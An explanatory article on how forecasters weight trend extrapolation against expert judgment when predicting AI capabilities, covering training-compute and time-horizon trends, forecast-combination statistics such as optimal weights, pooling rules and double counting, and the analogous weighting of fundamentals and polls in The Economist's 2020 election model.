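# Blending trend extrapolation and expert judgment in forecasts of AI capabilities

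## Trend extrapolation, expert judgment and the comparison with elections

Forecasters estimate what AI systems will be able to do, and when, in two main ways. In trend extrapolation, they fit a curve to past measurements and extend it. They also use expert judgment, often gathered through expert elicitation, which means collecting probabilities or dates from selected people by a fixed procedure. The two methods can give quite different answers, and anyone who wants a single forecast then has to decide how much weight to give each. Election forecasters face the same problem. They can predict a vote from the state of the economy or from opinion polls, and they have argued in public for years about how much to trust each.

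### From computing power to a date

The simplest trend forecasts of AI begin with training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. According to *Trends in AI*, a set of statistics that the research organisation Epoch AI updated in November 2026, training compute for frontier language models (the most capable of their time) has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months.

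To get from a growth rate to a date, a forecaster needs a threshold, meaning the amount of compute at which they expect some capability to appear. If compute grows by the same factor every year, then after n years it equals the current level times that factor to the power n. Setting this equal to the threshold and solving for n gives:

years = log(threshold ÷ current level) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

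At 5x a year, a thousandfold increase in training compute takes log 1000 ÷ log 5, or about 4.3 years. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists is for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. It used roughly 5 × 10^26 operations. If the trend holds, a run a thousand times larger would come in late 2029.

The time needed for a thousandfold increase is not very sensitive to the growth rate. It falls from 5.0 years at 4x a year to 3.9 years at 6x, the two ends of Epoch AI's 90% interval. For AI models of all kinds since 2010, Epoch AI measures growth of 4.4x a year, most of it from higher spending. At that rate, a thousandfold increase takes 4.7 years.

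Counting operations leaves out better algorithms, which achieve the same result with fewer operations. Forecasters often use effective compute instead, which is training compute adjusted for those improvements. Its growth factor is the growth factor of training compute multiplied by that of algorithmic efficiency. Suppose, for illustration, that better algorithms halve the operations needed each year. Effective compute then grows by a factor of 5 × 2 = 10 a year, and the thousandfold increase takes three years instead of 4.3. Algorithmic efficiency is harder to estimate than training compute. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) call its growth difficult to forecast, especially where progress comes from private companies' unpublished techniques.

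Much more of the uncertainty comes from the threshold. The best-known attempt to set one is the "biological anchors" model that Ajeya Cotra published in 2020. Cotra asked how much computation nature needed to produce general intelligence, and used several candidate answers as thresholds for transformative AI, roughly AI that changes the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did. According to Epoch AI's review of such models, the thresholds range from 10^24 operations, a low estimate of the computation a brain performs over a human lifetime, to 10^52, a high estimate of the computation evolution performed on the way to a human brain. Grok 4's training compute already exceeds the lowest threshold. At 5x a year, or a factor of ten every 1.4 years, training compute alone would reach the highest about 36 years after Grok 4. Cotra spread probability over the candidates, added estimates of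 algorithmic progress, hardware prices and willingness to spend, and arrived at a median of about 2050. The arithmetic is easy, but Sarma and colleagues object that the model assumes the step from a quantity of compute to a capability without demonstrating it.

### Measuring capability directly

A forecaster can avoid that step by extrapolating the trend in a measure of performance. The measure is usually a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. One example is MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. Sarma and colleagues report that accuracy on it rose from about 44% for GPT-3 in 2020 to over 86% for several frontier models by 2024. A single benchmark makes a poor trend line because scores cannot pass 100%. Once models come near the top, the benchmark is "saturated" and the curve flattens whether or not the models are still improving.

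The time horizon, a measure developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has no such ceiling. It is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a given success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how it is measured. METR times skilled professionals on tasks mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, then has an AI agent attempt the same tasks, usually six times each. It fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to show how the agent's chance of success changes with the human time, and finds the task length at which that chance is 50%, or 80% for a stricter standard. GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes.

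That figure describes the difficulty of tasks, not how long the agent works. When agents complete a task, they usually do so several times faster than people. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so the figure does not mean that GPT-5 had an even chance on every task of that length.

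Time horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so the formula above applies to them too. Going from a five-hour horizon to a 40-hour working week takes three doublings. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the models were the same. That change shortens the forecast time for three doublings from about sixteen months to thirteen. The measurement problem has grown since then, because METR regarded horizons above 16 hours as unreliable on that set of tasks. In November 2026 it published an update with longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports from the update that recent models can finish tasks of about a working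 week and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

Equal doublings of the time horizon may also not be equal amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty was nearly flat across tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside the flat range, the relation was close to the one METR assumed, which gives some support to extrapolations from horizons of hours.

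Another way round saturation is to join many benchmarks together. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single score for a model that Epoch AI computes from results on 41 benchmarks. The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who give each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and fit all of them at once to the equation

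score = σ(α(C − D))

where σ is an S-shaped function running from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Since many models have taken several benchmarks, the overlaps fix the relative difficulty of tests that no single model has taken together, and a new, harder benchmark can extend the scale upwards.

Epoch AI set the scale's arbitrary units so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, and only differences between scores are meaningful. In Epoch AI's data, OpenAI's o1-mini, from September 2024, scores about 137, and o3, from April 2025, scores about 147. The best score at any time has risen linearly since September 2024, by 14 points a year, so a forecaster can extrapolate by simple division, without logarithms. At that rate, another 20 points, the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5, would take a little over 1.4 years.

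Ho and colleagues made a forecast of this sort on an earlier scale, where GPT-5 scored about 2.7. They extended growth of 0.55 units a year and got a score of about 4.4 by October 2028. Because few readers would know what 4.4 means, they used the past relation between capability scores and time horizons to convert it into a horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. They call the extrapolation naive because it doesn't account for what drives the trend.

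Even a good index does not directly measure what people want to know. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard the organisation sets for an employee. To forecast what work AI will be able to do by some date, a forecaster therefore has to predict both the index score and what a model with that score could do.

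### Asking people

In expert elicitation, researchers ask experts directly about the outcome of interest. A typical example is the 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. Sarma and colleagues report that the survey's median date for a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" was 2047. Respondents did not have to choose a metric or a threshold, and they could consider anything they knew.

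The drawback is that answers depend heavily on the question. When the same survey asked about "full automation of labor", the median was 2116, 69 years later. Part of that gap is reasonable, because automating all labor requires companies to deploy the technology as well as invent it. But Sarma and colleagues also count the gap as a framing effect, and estimate that wording alone, with the definition held fixed, shifts answers by ten to fifteen years.

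Forecasters need not be AI specialists. Superforecasters are chosen for their record of accurate probability forecasts, usually on world events that resolve within about a year. Samotsvety is a team of superforecasters who qualified through strong results in forecasting contests. Eight of its members forecast when an AI system would pass a demanding version of the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person.

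The usual measure for such records is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Someone who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a person who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

In practice, judgment and extrapolation are rarely separate. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains a forecast Cotra made in January 2026 of the longest 50% time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The longest measured by then was about five hours. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year since 2019, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December. But recent doublings might have been faster than the long-run trend, so Cotra raised the median to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile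 of 15 and an 80th of 40. The initial figure came from extrapolation alone, and Cotra's judgment about which stretch of the trend to believe added the last few hours.

### Fundamentals, polls and the proposed comparison

Election forecasters also have two kinds of evidence. One is polls of how people intend to vote. The other, called fundamentals, includes economic growth, whether the incumbent is running again and, in some models, the president's approval rating. Forecasters fit a model to the fundamentals and results of past elections, then enter this year's values to predict the vote share. They can do this months before the campaign is fully under way.

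In the proposed comparison, trends in AI correspond to fundamentals and expert answers correspond to polls. Trends and fundamentals both rely on measured quantities and a relation that held in the past. Experts and poll respondents can both take recent news into account, but voters report what they themselves intend to do, while experts report what they think will happen. In both fields, forecasters must also decide how much weight to give each forecast in a combined one, based on very few past cases. The United States held only twenty presidential elections from 1948 to 2024. For artificial general intelligence, the subject of most of the long-range AI forecasts, Sarma and colleagues find no body of resolved forecasts that could be used to check any forecaster's accuracy.

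### Three questions that arguments about weights run together

People who argue about trend extrapolation and expert judgment are often addressing different questions. Some are asking which has been more accurate. A fair answer requires track records in which both forecast the same quantity over the same period. For example, a forecast date for a training run of 5 × 10^29 operations can't be compared with one for the full automation of labor, whether or not either forecast proves correct.

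The weight each forecast should get depends on its accuracy and on error correlation, the degree to which two forecasts tend to be wrong in the same direction at the same time. Suppose the trend points to a benchmark score of 60% at the end of the year, experts expect 85%, and the actual score is 70%. The experts did worse than the trend, but the plain average of the two forecasts, 72.5%, is closer than either. If the experts had said 55%, they would have been just as far off, but averaging would have made the trend forecast worse because both forecasts were too low. Some error correlation is likely in AI forecasting because experts look at the trend charts. Epoch AI's review notes that judgment-based forecasts in general may already include explicit models among their inputs. Averaging Cotra's 24 hours with the 20-hour trend would therefore count the trend twice.

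A forecaster's past accuracy may not carry over when conditions change. The ECI frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, compared with 6 points a year for the older kind of model. A trend line fitted to the older kind could have an excellent record and still be the wrong line to extend. Experts may notice such a change sooner, or may announce one that has not happened. A source with the poorer record can therefore deserve more weight than it did before the change, if the change reduces the other source's accuracy more.

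## What a weight means and how to calculate it

In the earlier example, the trend forecast was 60% and the expert forecast was 85%. Giving the trend 60% of the weight would have produced the actual score of 70%, but nobody could have known that beforehand. A forecaster can only choose the weights that would make the combined error smallest on average.

The theory starts with *The Combination of Forecasts* by John Bates and Clive Granger (1969), which combined two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers, using the past errors of each to set the weights. Bates and Granger found that the combination could have a lower average squared error than either set alone. They observed that people with two forecasts usually tried to find the better one and discarded the other. They thought this unwise because the discarded forecast nearly always contained some independent information, either because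 it used variables the other left out or because it assumed a different relationship between the variables.

### The weight that minimises squared error

Let e₁ and e₂ be the errors of the two forecasts, and assume for now that neither is biased, so that each is too high as often as too low. If forecast 1 has weight w₁, the combined forecast has the error

w₁e₁ + (1 − w₁)e₂

Write s₁ and s₂ for the typical sizes of the two errors (the square root of the average squared error) and r for the error correlation. Squaring the combined error and averaging gives

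w₁²s₁² + (1 − w₁)²s₂² + 2w₁(1 − w₁)·r·s₁·s₂

Plotted against w₁, this is a U-shaped curve. At its lowest point the slope is zero:

w₁s₁² − (1 − w₁)s₂² + (1 − 2w₁)·r·s₁·s₂ = 0

Solving for w₁ gives the optimal weight:

w₁ = (s₂² − r·s₁·s₂) ÷ (s₁² + s₂² − 2r·s₁·s₂)

Suppose forecast 1 is typically wrong by 4 points and forecast 2 by 3 points. The table shows the formula's results at different error correlations, alongside those of a plain average.

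| Error correlation | Best weight for the weaker forecast | Typical error with the best weights | Typical error with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 2.40 | 2.50 |
| 0.5 | 23% | 2.88 | 3.04 |
| 0.75 | 0% | 3.00 | 3.28 |
| 0.9 | −53% | 2.84 | 3.41 |

With uncorrelated errors, the weaker forecast gets more than a third of the weight, and including it cuts the typical error from 3 points to 2.4. At a correlation of 0.5, most of that gain is gone, and a plain average is slightly worse than the better forecast alone. The weaker forecast adds nothing at a correlation of 0.75, which is the ratio of the two error sizes, 3 ÷ 4. The weights change with the correlation even though Forecast 1 is equally accurate in every row of the table, so a weight is not a measure of accuracy.

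Above that ratio the weight turns negative. If the weaker forecast has much the same errors as the better one, only larger, then when it is the higher of the two, this suggests both are too high and the best estimate is below both. Forecasters rarely use negative weights, and there is good reason for caution. Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023), in *Too similar to combine?*, found that negative weights emerge when the forecasts are highly correlated and about equally accurate, which is also when estimates of the weights are least stable.

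The error sizes have to come from forecasts made equally far ahead. Election forecasters, for example, give polls more weight as election day approaches.

### Removing a bias, and living with one

If a source has a known bias, the forecaster should correct the forecast before calculating its weight. Suppose forecast 2, with its typical error of 3 points, also runs 4 points too low on average. Adding 4 points to it restores the situation in the first row of the table. Without that correction, its typical error is √(3² + 4²) = 5 points. The formula then cuts its weight from 64% to 39%, and the combined error rises from 2.4 to 3.1 points, so reducing the weight is a poor substitute for correcting the bias. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022), a review of fifty years of this research, describes a regression of past outcomes on past forecasts, with a constant term that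 corrects the bias automatically.

A forecaster with few past cases doesn't know the bias very well. The average of n errors is uncertain by about s ÷ √n, where s is the typical error. With five cases and a typical error of 3 points, that is 1.3 points. Correcting a bias smaller than that will probably do more harm than good. One option is to correct only part of the error. In *Corrected Forecast Combinations*, a study of the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, adding about half of the latest combined error to the next average forecast often improved accuracy noticeably. If the last average was 10 points too low, the forecaster would raise the next one by 5.

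A bias that both sources share is worse, since it passes through any weights that add up to one. Suppose an unforeseen development makes both the trend and the experts 4 points too low, on top of their own uncorrelated errors of 4 and 3 points. The best weight for the weaker forecast is still 36%, because the weights don't affect the shared error, but the typical combined error rises from 2.4 points to 4.7. Kim, Byun and colleagues (2026) found this problem in *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes*, which combined forecasts of electricity demand in seven European zones. When those forecasts had learned from provisional demand figures, the combination improved on the original forecast in only four zones, judged by the final figures. When they had learned from the final figures, it improved in all seven. Changing the weights could not have fixed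 the problem. If trend and experts might both miss the same change in AI progress, the combined forecast should have a wider interval.

### Why equal weights are hard to beat

The formula assumes that the forecaster knows s₁, s₂ and r. In practice, forecasters estimate them from past errors, and the resulting weights have a disappointing record. Stock and Watson (2004), in *Combination Forecasts of Output Growth in a Seven-Country Data Set*, forecast economic growth using up to 73 predictors per country and data from 1959 to 1999. Forecasts from single predictors were unstable and, on average, worse than a forecast based on growth's own past values. Combinations often beat that benchmark, and the most successful ones, such as the plain average, had weights that depended least on the predictors' recent performance. Stock and Watson called the repeated success of simple combinations over sophisticated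 ones the "forecast combination puzzle". The puzzle has persisted, and Wang and colleagues report that a plain average took third place for yearly data in the M4 competition, a large public contest between forecasting methods.

Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, traced it to errors in the estimated weights. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues (2016), in *The forecast combination puzzle*, worked out the theory. When the estimated weight is independent of the new forecasts, estimating it adds this amount to the average squared error:

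variance of the estimated weight × variance of the gap between the two forecasts

Using a fixed but wrong weight also raises the expected squared error, by the squared distance from the best weight times the variance of the same gap. Comparing the two increases shows that equal weights are more accurate whenever the estimated weight is typically off by more than the distance between the best weight and 50%. In the example with uncorrelated errors, the best weight is 36%, so an estimated weight is worth using only if it is typically within 14 percentage points of that.

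Estimating the weight from past cases takes more data than one might think. If the errors are normally distributed and their distribution stays the same over time, a weight estimated from n past cases has a variance of about 0.23 ÷ (n − 2) in this example. With five cases, the estimated weight is typically off by 28 percentage points and the combined forecast by 2.77 points, compared with 2.50 for a plain average. The estimated weight needs about 14 cases to match the plain average. With twenty cases, the number of postwar US presidential elections, it reduces the typical error only slightly, from 2.50 points to 2.47.

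Claeskens and colleagues ran a similar test by simulation, with 30 past observations and a million repetitions. When the two forecasts were about equally accurate, weights estimated with the full formula made the variance of the combined error 3 to 4% larger than a plain average did. When one forecast was much better than the other, estimated weights reduced the variance by up to about 15%. The case for equal weights therefore depends on the sources being roughly similar in accuracy. If their errors are uncorrelated, a plain average beats the better source alone only when the weaker source's typical error is less than about 1.7 times as large. If the typical errors were 9 points and 3 points, the combined forecast's typical error would be about 3.3 points with weights estimated from only five past cases, compared with 4.7 points with equal weights.

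A middle course is to estimate the error sizes but treat the correlation as zero, which reduces the weight formula to s₂² ÷ (s₁² + s₂²). Smith and Wallis recommend this over the full formula because the correlation is hard to estimate, and in simulations by Claeskens and colleagues it lost little accuracy even when the sources were equally good. The rule is meant for noisy data, so someone who knows on other grounds that two sources share most of their information shouldn't treat them as independent.

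Estimation error may not fully explain the puzzle. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) lists other explanations, including lasting changes in the process that produces the data, which make past errors a bad guide to future ones. In *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, Frazier and colleagues (2023) show that the usual statistical tests can hardly distinguish two combinations of the same forecasts unless the weights are very different. On this view, sophisticated weights often fail to show an advantage because the advantage is too small to detect. This fits the first row of the table well, where the best weights improve on equal ones by a tenth of a point. Averages are also not certain to beat the individual forecasts. Kim and colleagues cite a re-examination of an earlier contest, M3, in which a combination beat two of its three components only a little more than half the time.

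AI forecasters usually have only a handful of resolved cases, which favours starting from equal weights and moving away only for a strong reason. Twenty benchmarks that resolve in the same year count as fewer than twenty independent cases, because one surprise can affect them all. Wang and colleagues describe methods that pull estimated weights towards a starting value. In a simple version, the forecaster treats the equal weights as if they came from a stated number of earlier cases, chosen by judgment, such as 15. If the weight estimated from five real cases is then 20%, the result is (15 × 50% + 5 × 20%) ÷ 20, or 42.5%.

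### Combining whole distributions

Forecasts of when AI will reach some level of capability are usually probability distributions over dates, so anyone combining them has to choose a method as well as a weight. Suppose a survey in January 2025 asked two people when an AI system would first pass a certain test. One expected 2028 and the other 2045. Each distribution is a bell curve, with a standard deviation of one year for the first person and four years for the second, and the two have equal weights.

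The linear pool averages the probabilities. For any date, the chance that the system has arrived by then is

w₁ × forecaster 1's probability + (1 − w₁) × forecaster 2's probability

*Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) applies the same rule to the timing of weather events. Another method, quantile averaging, takes the mean of the two forecasters' 10% dates, then of their 50% dates, and so on. The logarithmic pool raises each curve to the power of its weight, multiplies the two together, and rescales the product so that the probabilities add up to one. Wallis (2011), in *Combining Forecasts*, gives the formulas behind the linear and logarithmic rows of this table.

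| Method | Result | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | Two peaks, at 2028 and 2045 | 9.0 years |
| Averaging the dates | One peak, in mid-2036 | 2.5 years |
| Logarithmic pool | One peak, at 2029 | 1.4 years |

Averaging the dates produces a confident forecast of 2036, even though the 2045 forecaster gave that year a chance of about 1% and the 2028 forecaster gave it practically none. The linear pool keeps both opinions, with about a 50% chance of arrival by the start of 2031 and very little probability for several years after that.

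The logarithmic pool peaks close to 2028 because the 2028 forecaster's curve is narrower, and multiplying the curves gives narrow ones more influence. If both forecasters had been equally sure, the pool would also have peaked in mid-2036. How far to trust its answer therefore depends on whether the 2028 forecaster's confidence is justified.

Using the median doesn't help with two forecasts, because the median of two dates is their average. If a third forecaster expects 2030, the median is 2030 and the mean is 2034. If the latest of the three dates then moved from 2045 to 2100, the median would still be 2030, but the mean would rise to 2053. This resistance to extreme forecasts makes the median attractive for surveys, although Wang and colleagues find little consensus on whether it is more accurate than the mean.

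The median of the linear pool, which people use when they want one headline date, can shift by a decade when a weight changes by ten points. With equal weights it falls in 2031, in the gap between the peaks. It moves to 2029 if the 2028 forecaster gets 55% of the weight, and to 2039 if that forecaster gets 45%. Nobody can estimate the weight to within ten points, so it is more informative to report the probability of arrival by several dates.

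The right method depends on why the forecasters disagree. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, worked out the conditions for yes-or-no questions. Averaging probabilities is correct when exactly one of several cases applies and each report gives the right probability for its own case. The weight on a report is then the probability that its case applies. If the 2028 forecaster assumes that present methods will suffice and the 2045 forecaster assumes that they won't, the linear pool is the natural choice, and a weight of 50% means an even chance that present methods suffice. The optimal-weight formula applies when both sources are noisy measurements of one quantity, so a value between them is a sensible guess.

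People who favour logarithmic pooling usually assume that the forecasters are calibrated, meaning that events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. In an example from *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022), one expert gives an outcome a 0.1% chance and another gives it 50%. The logarithmic pool is about 3%, and the linear pool, which is the plain average, is about 25%. A calibrated expert needs very strong evidence to say 0.1%, while 50% may reflect no evidence at all, so 3% is reasonable. The forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers someone who has no idea which of two experts to trust, one saying 1% and the other 10%. It recommends the linear pool, 5.5%, over the logarithmic pool, 3.2%. The two arguments are compatible, because uncertainty about which expert to trust is close to the condition under which Tammet and colleagues find averaging correct.

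Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, show that linear pooling tends to widen the result, so that a pool of calibrated forecasts is too spread out. This may also be why it works well in practice, because individual forecasts are often too narrow. Averaging the dates gives the same mean and always a narrower distribution, as Lichtendahl and colleagues (2013) prove in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) contains a proof that date averaging is better calibrated than the linear pool under certain conditions, but still not fully calibrated. Forecasters of AI dates often disagree about how the world works, so a distribution that is too wide seems less dangerous than one that is too narrow.

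*Forecasting*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, recommends combining trend extrapolation with historical base rates as a mixture, which is another name for a linear pool, but the central figure in its example comes from averaging the numbers. In the example, base rates suggest three to four years between breakthroughs and the trend suggests one and a half to two. The chapter gives a combined answer of two to three years, with wider intervals. A mixture of the two ranges would put most of its probability on either side of two to three years.

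### When the experts have already seen the trend

Suppose extrapolating a compute trend gives a 50% time horizon of 20 hours at the end of the year. Three experts look at the chart, and each averages the trend's 20 hours with a private estimate based on other evidence. The private estimates are 28, 32 and 18 hours, so the experts report 24, 26 and 19. The mean of their reports is 23 hours.

If the trend and the three private estimates are equally accurate and their errors are independent, the best forecast is the plain average of all four numbers, 24.5 hours. The experts' mean is lower because the trend makes up half of each expert's answer, so it has half the weight in the mean when it should have a quarter. A forecaster who then gives the panel's mean and the trend equal weight gets 21.5 hours and raises the trend's total weight to 75%. This is double counting, and the forecaster may not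 notice it because the stated weights are equal.

Wallis, building on a later article by Granger, shows that the average of many forecasts generally gives too much weight to information that all the forecasters share, and derives a correction. In this example, the correction multiplies the experts' mean by 1.5 and subtracts half of the trend forecast: 1.5 × 23 − 0.5 × 20 = 24.5. The optimal-weight formula gives the same answer. The error correlation between the panel and the trend is 0.87, well above the ratio of their error sizes, 0.58, so the best weight for the trend is −50%. The weight is negative even though the trend is good evidence, because the panel's mean already gives the trend too much weight.

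Double counting can also exaggerate a conclusion if the forecaster multiplies odds, which is the correct way to combine two independent pieces of evidence that start from even odds. Suppose the trend alone makes an event 80% likely, or 4 to 1. An expert starts from that figure, finds independent evidence that doubles the odds, and reports 8 to 1, or 89%. Multiplying the two reports gives 32 to 1, or 97%, because it counts the trend twice. Tammet and colleagues' remedy is to divide the result once by the shared starting odds, which gives 8 to 1. Averaging the two probabilities gives 84%, which is too low because it discards part of what the expert found.

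Both corrections require knowing how much the experts relied on the trend, which a survey of final answers doesn't show. It can be estimated indirectly. Wallis describes how Christopher Crowe, studying economic growth forecasts for 38 countries, used revisions to past average forecasts to measure how much the average relied on public information. Correcting for this reliance would have reduced the typical error for 2007 and 2008 by about 5%. Surveys can also collect the missing information directly. *Tell Me Why* (2025) describes "pivoting" methods, which ask people for their own forecast and for the forecast they expect others to give. If an expert says 26 hours and expects colleagues to say 20, the six-hour difference is a clue to what that expert knows that the others don't.

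A cruder remedy is extremizing, which moves an average probability away from 50% to make up for the information that averaging dilutes. Tammet and colleagues cite studies in which it improved scores in forecasting tournaments. If two forecasters started from even odds, their average needs no adjustment when both relied on the same evidence, but its log-odds should be doubled when their evidence is independent. Two reports of 80% could therefore justify a combined forecast anywhere from 80% to 94%, depending on how much both forecasters relied on the same trend chart.

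## How election forecasters weigh fundamentals against polls

The weight formula uses an error size for each source, and the error size for polls shrinks as the election approaches. Polls predict a November vote much better the day before than in June. Many forecasters therefore build one statistical model of how the economy, public opinion and polls are connected. The model produces a new weight every day, so they don't have to choose one directly.

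The Economist's model for the 2020 US presidential election is a convenient example because its builders published the code. Heidemanns, Gelman and Morris (2020), in *An Updated Dynamic Bayesian Forecasting Model for the 2020 Election*, describe it as partially pooling two separate predictions, one from fundamentals and one from polls.

### The Economist's 2020 model, step by step

The forecasters begin with a regression that predicts the national vote from fundamentals. Morris (2020), in *Innovations in poll aggregation and election forecasting*, lists the inputs as an index of economic growth, the president's approval rating, whether an incumbent is on the ballot, and the share of swing voters. The regression covers the eighteen elections from 1948 to 2016. When the forecasters predicted each election from the other seventeen, the typical error was 2.6 points of the two-party vote, which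 leaves out minor candidates.

A second regression turns the national prediction into one for each state, based mainly on how the state leaned in the previous two elections. Together, the two regressions give the model its starting estimate of opinion on election day, which Bayesian statisticians call a prior. The spread of this prior reflects the errors of both regressions.

Polls then update the prior. The model breaks down each state poll roughly like this:

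poll result = opinion in that state on that day + polling error shared by all polls in the state + effects of the pollster, method and population + random noise

The calculation uses a transformed scale that keeps every percentage between 0 and 100. The model treats a national poll like a state poll, but with a weighted average of the states in place of a single state. If one firm's results run two points more Democratic than everyone else's, the model attributes most of the gap to the firm. It also accounts for whether pollsters adjust their samples to have the right mix of party supporters, because without that adjustment an apparent swing may only mean that one party's supporters have become more willing to answer surveys.

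Opinion can change between a poll and the election, so the forecasters model it as a random walk, in which each day's opinion equals the next day's plus a small random change that averages zero. The walk starts on election day, with a prior based on the fundamentals, and runs backwards to the date of each poll. Earlier polls are therefore weaker evidence about the result.

The last component is polling error shared across states. *Information, incentives, and goals in election forecasts* (Gelman, Hullman and colleagues, 2020) cites research in which state polls missed by about twice their stated margins of error. In 2016, polls in some Midwestern states overestimated Hillary Clinton's support, partly because pollsters reached too many highly educated voters and did not adjust for it. Because such a mistake affects many states at once, the forecasters model the states' polling errors as correlated,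 most strongly between states with similar populations and voting histories.

Correlation between states' polling errors makes the national forecast much less certain. If polls had independent errors of 2.5 points in each of fifty equally sized states, the errors would nearly cancel out, leaving a national error of 0.35 points. With a correlation of 0.75 between the errors in every pair of states, the national error would be about 2.2 points.

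According to its forecast page, The Economist used the completed model to simulate 20,000 possible elections. A candidate's chance of winning was the share of simulations in which that candidate won the electoral college.

### How the assumed errors determine the weight

Nowhere in this procedure does anyone enter a weight for the fundamentals. A simplified national version shows where it comes from. Suppose that the fundamentals are typically wrong by 4 points and that the polling average misses current opinion by 2.5 points. Opinion also drifts, with a variance of 0.09 points² a day, or a typical daily change of 0.3 points. The variances of independent daily changes add up, so if the errors of the two sources are uncorrelated, the weight on fundamentals is

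(2.5² + 0.09 × days left) ÷ (4² + 2.5² + 0.09 × days left)

At 120 days this is 17.05 ÷ 33.05, or 52%.

| Days before the election | Typical error of polls as a forecast | Weight on fundamentals | Typical error of the combined forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4.9 | 60% | 3.1 |
| 120 | 4.1 | 52% | 2.9 |
| 60 | 3.4 | 42% | 2.6 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 31% | 2.2 |
| 0 | 2.5 | 28% | 2.1 |

The fundamentals are equally accurate in every row of the table. They lose weight because the polls become more accurate, and they keep 28% on election day because some polling error remains. Gelman (2020), in *So what's with that claim that Biden has a 96% chance*, illustrates this with a hypothetical case where the fundamentals put a candidate at 54% and the polls at 50%. With the weights in the table, the combined forecast would be 52.1% at 120 days and 51.1% on election day. When the two sources agree, as they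 roughly did in 2020, the weight doesn't affect the central forecast.

More polls would not push the weight on fundamentals to zero, because averaging polls does not remove the error they share. Kremp (2016) had 1,268 polls for a similar model of the 2016 election. If the errors of just twenty polls were independent, at 2.5 points each, their average would be off by less than 0.6 points and the fundamentals would deserve only 2% of the weight on election day. Forecasters can't measure the shared error during a campaign, since polls that all lean the same way look like polls that are all correct. They assume it averages zero and estimate its likely size from past elections. *Grappling with uncertainty in forecasting the 2024 U.S. presidential election* (Gelman, Goodrich and Han, 2024) describes the 2024 version of the model, for which Gelman put the uncertainty about national polling bias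 on election day at roughly 2.5 points.

The weight given to fundamentals also depends on whether the forecaster is estimating opinion on election day or on the day of a poll. Morris describes estimates that lean more on fundamentals when the election is further away, which fits a forecast for election day. *The Bayesian Infinitesimal Jackknife for Variance* (2023), which uses the same model as an example, describes the model pulling polls towards the fundamentals less when the election is further away, which fits an estimate of opinion on the day of the poll. At 120 days before the election, the fundamentals get 52% of the weight in the illustrative forecast but only 19% in the estimate of current opinion. In Gelman's example, those weights put support at 50.8% today and 52.1% on election day, so the forecast includes a movement of 1.3 points towards the fundamentals. Gelman and colleagues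 think a good forecast should include such movements. They argue that in July 1988 a well-informed forecaster should have allowed for the coming shift towards George H. W. Bush.

### Where judgment comes back in

Forecasters who derive the weight from error sizes still have to use judgment to choose those sizes. Heidemanns and colleagues began with values they found reasonable, such as a 3% polling error based on historical data, and then checked whether the model's output looked sensible. Gelman, Goodrich and Han similarly set the rate of drift to be high enough to allow plausible changes over half a year, but low enough for early forecasts to be informative. They note that polls have been very steady in recent campaigns, whereas large swings were common in earlier decades.

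Doubling the drift variance in the example would raise the weight on fundamentals 120 days before the election from 52% to 64%, but leave the election-day weight at 28%. The assumed error of the fundamentals affects the weight at every stage. The example assumes an error of 4 points, which is more cautious than the 2.6 points Morris reports. Using 2.6 would raise the election-day weight to 48%. Morris's estimate is uncertain because it is based on only eighteen elections. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the 95% interval is roughly 2.0 to 3.8 points, which corresponds to election-day weights from 62% down to 30%.

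These differences can change the forecast chance of winning. Gelman and colleagues give an example in which Joe Biden needed 51.7% of the two-party vote to win the electoral college. With a typical error of 2 points, a forecast of 54% gave him an 87.5% chance of winning, and a forecast of 53.5% gave him an 81.6% chance. If polls and fundamentals are four points apart, changing the weight by about 12 percentage points moves the forecast by that half point.

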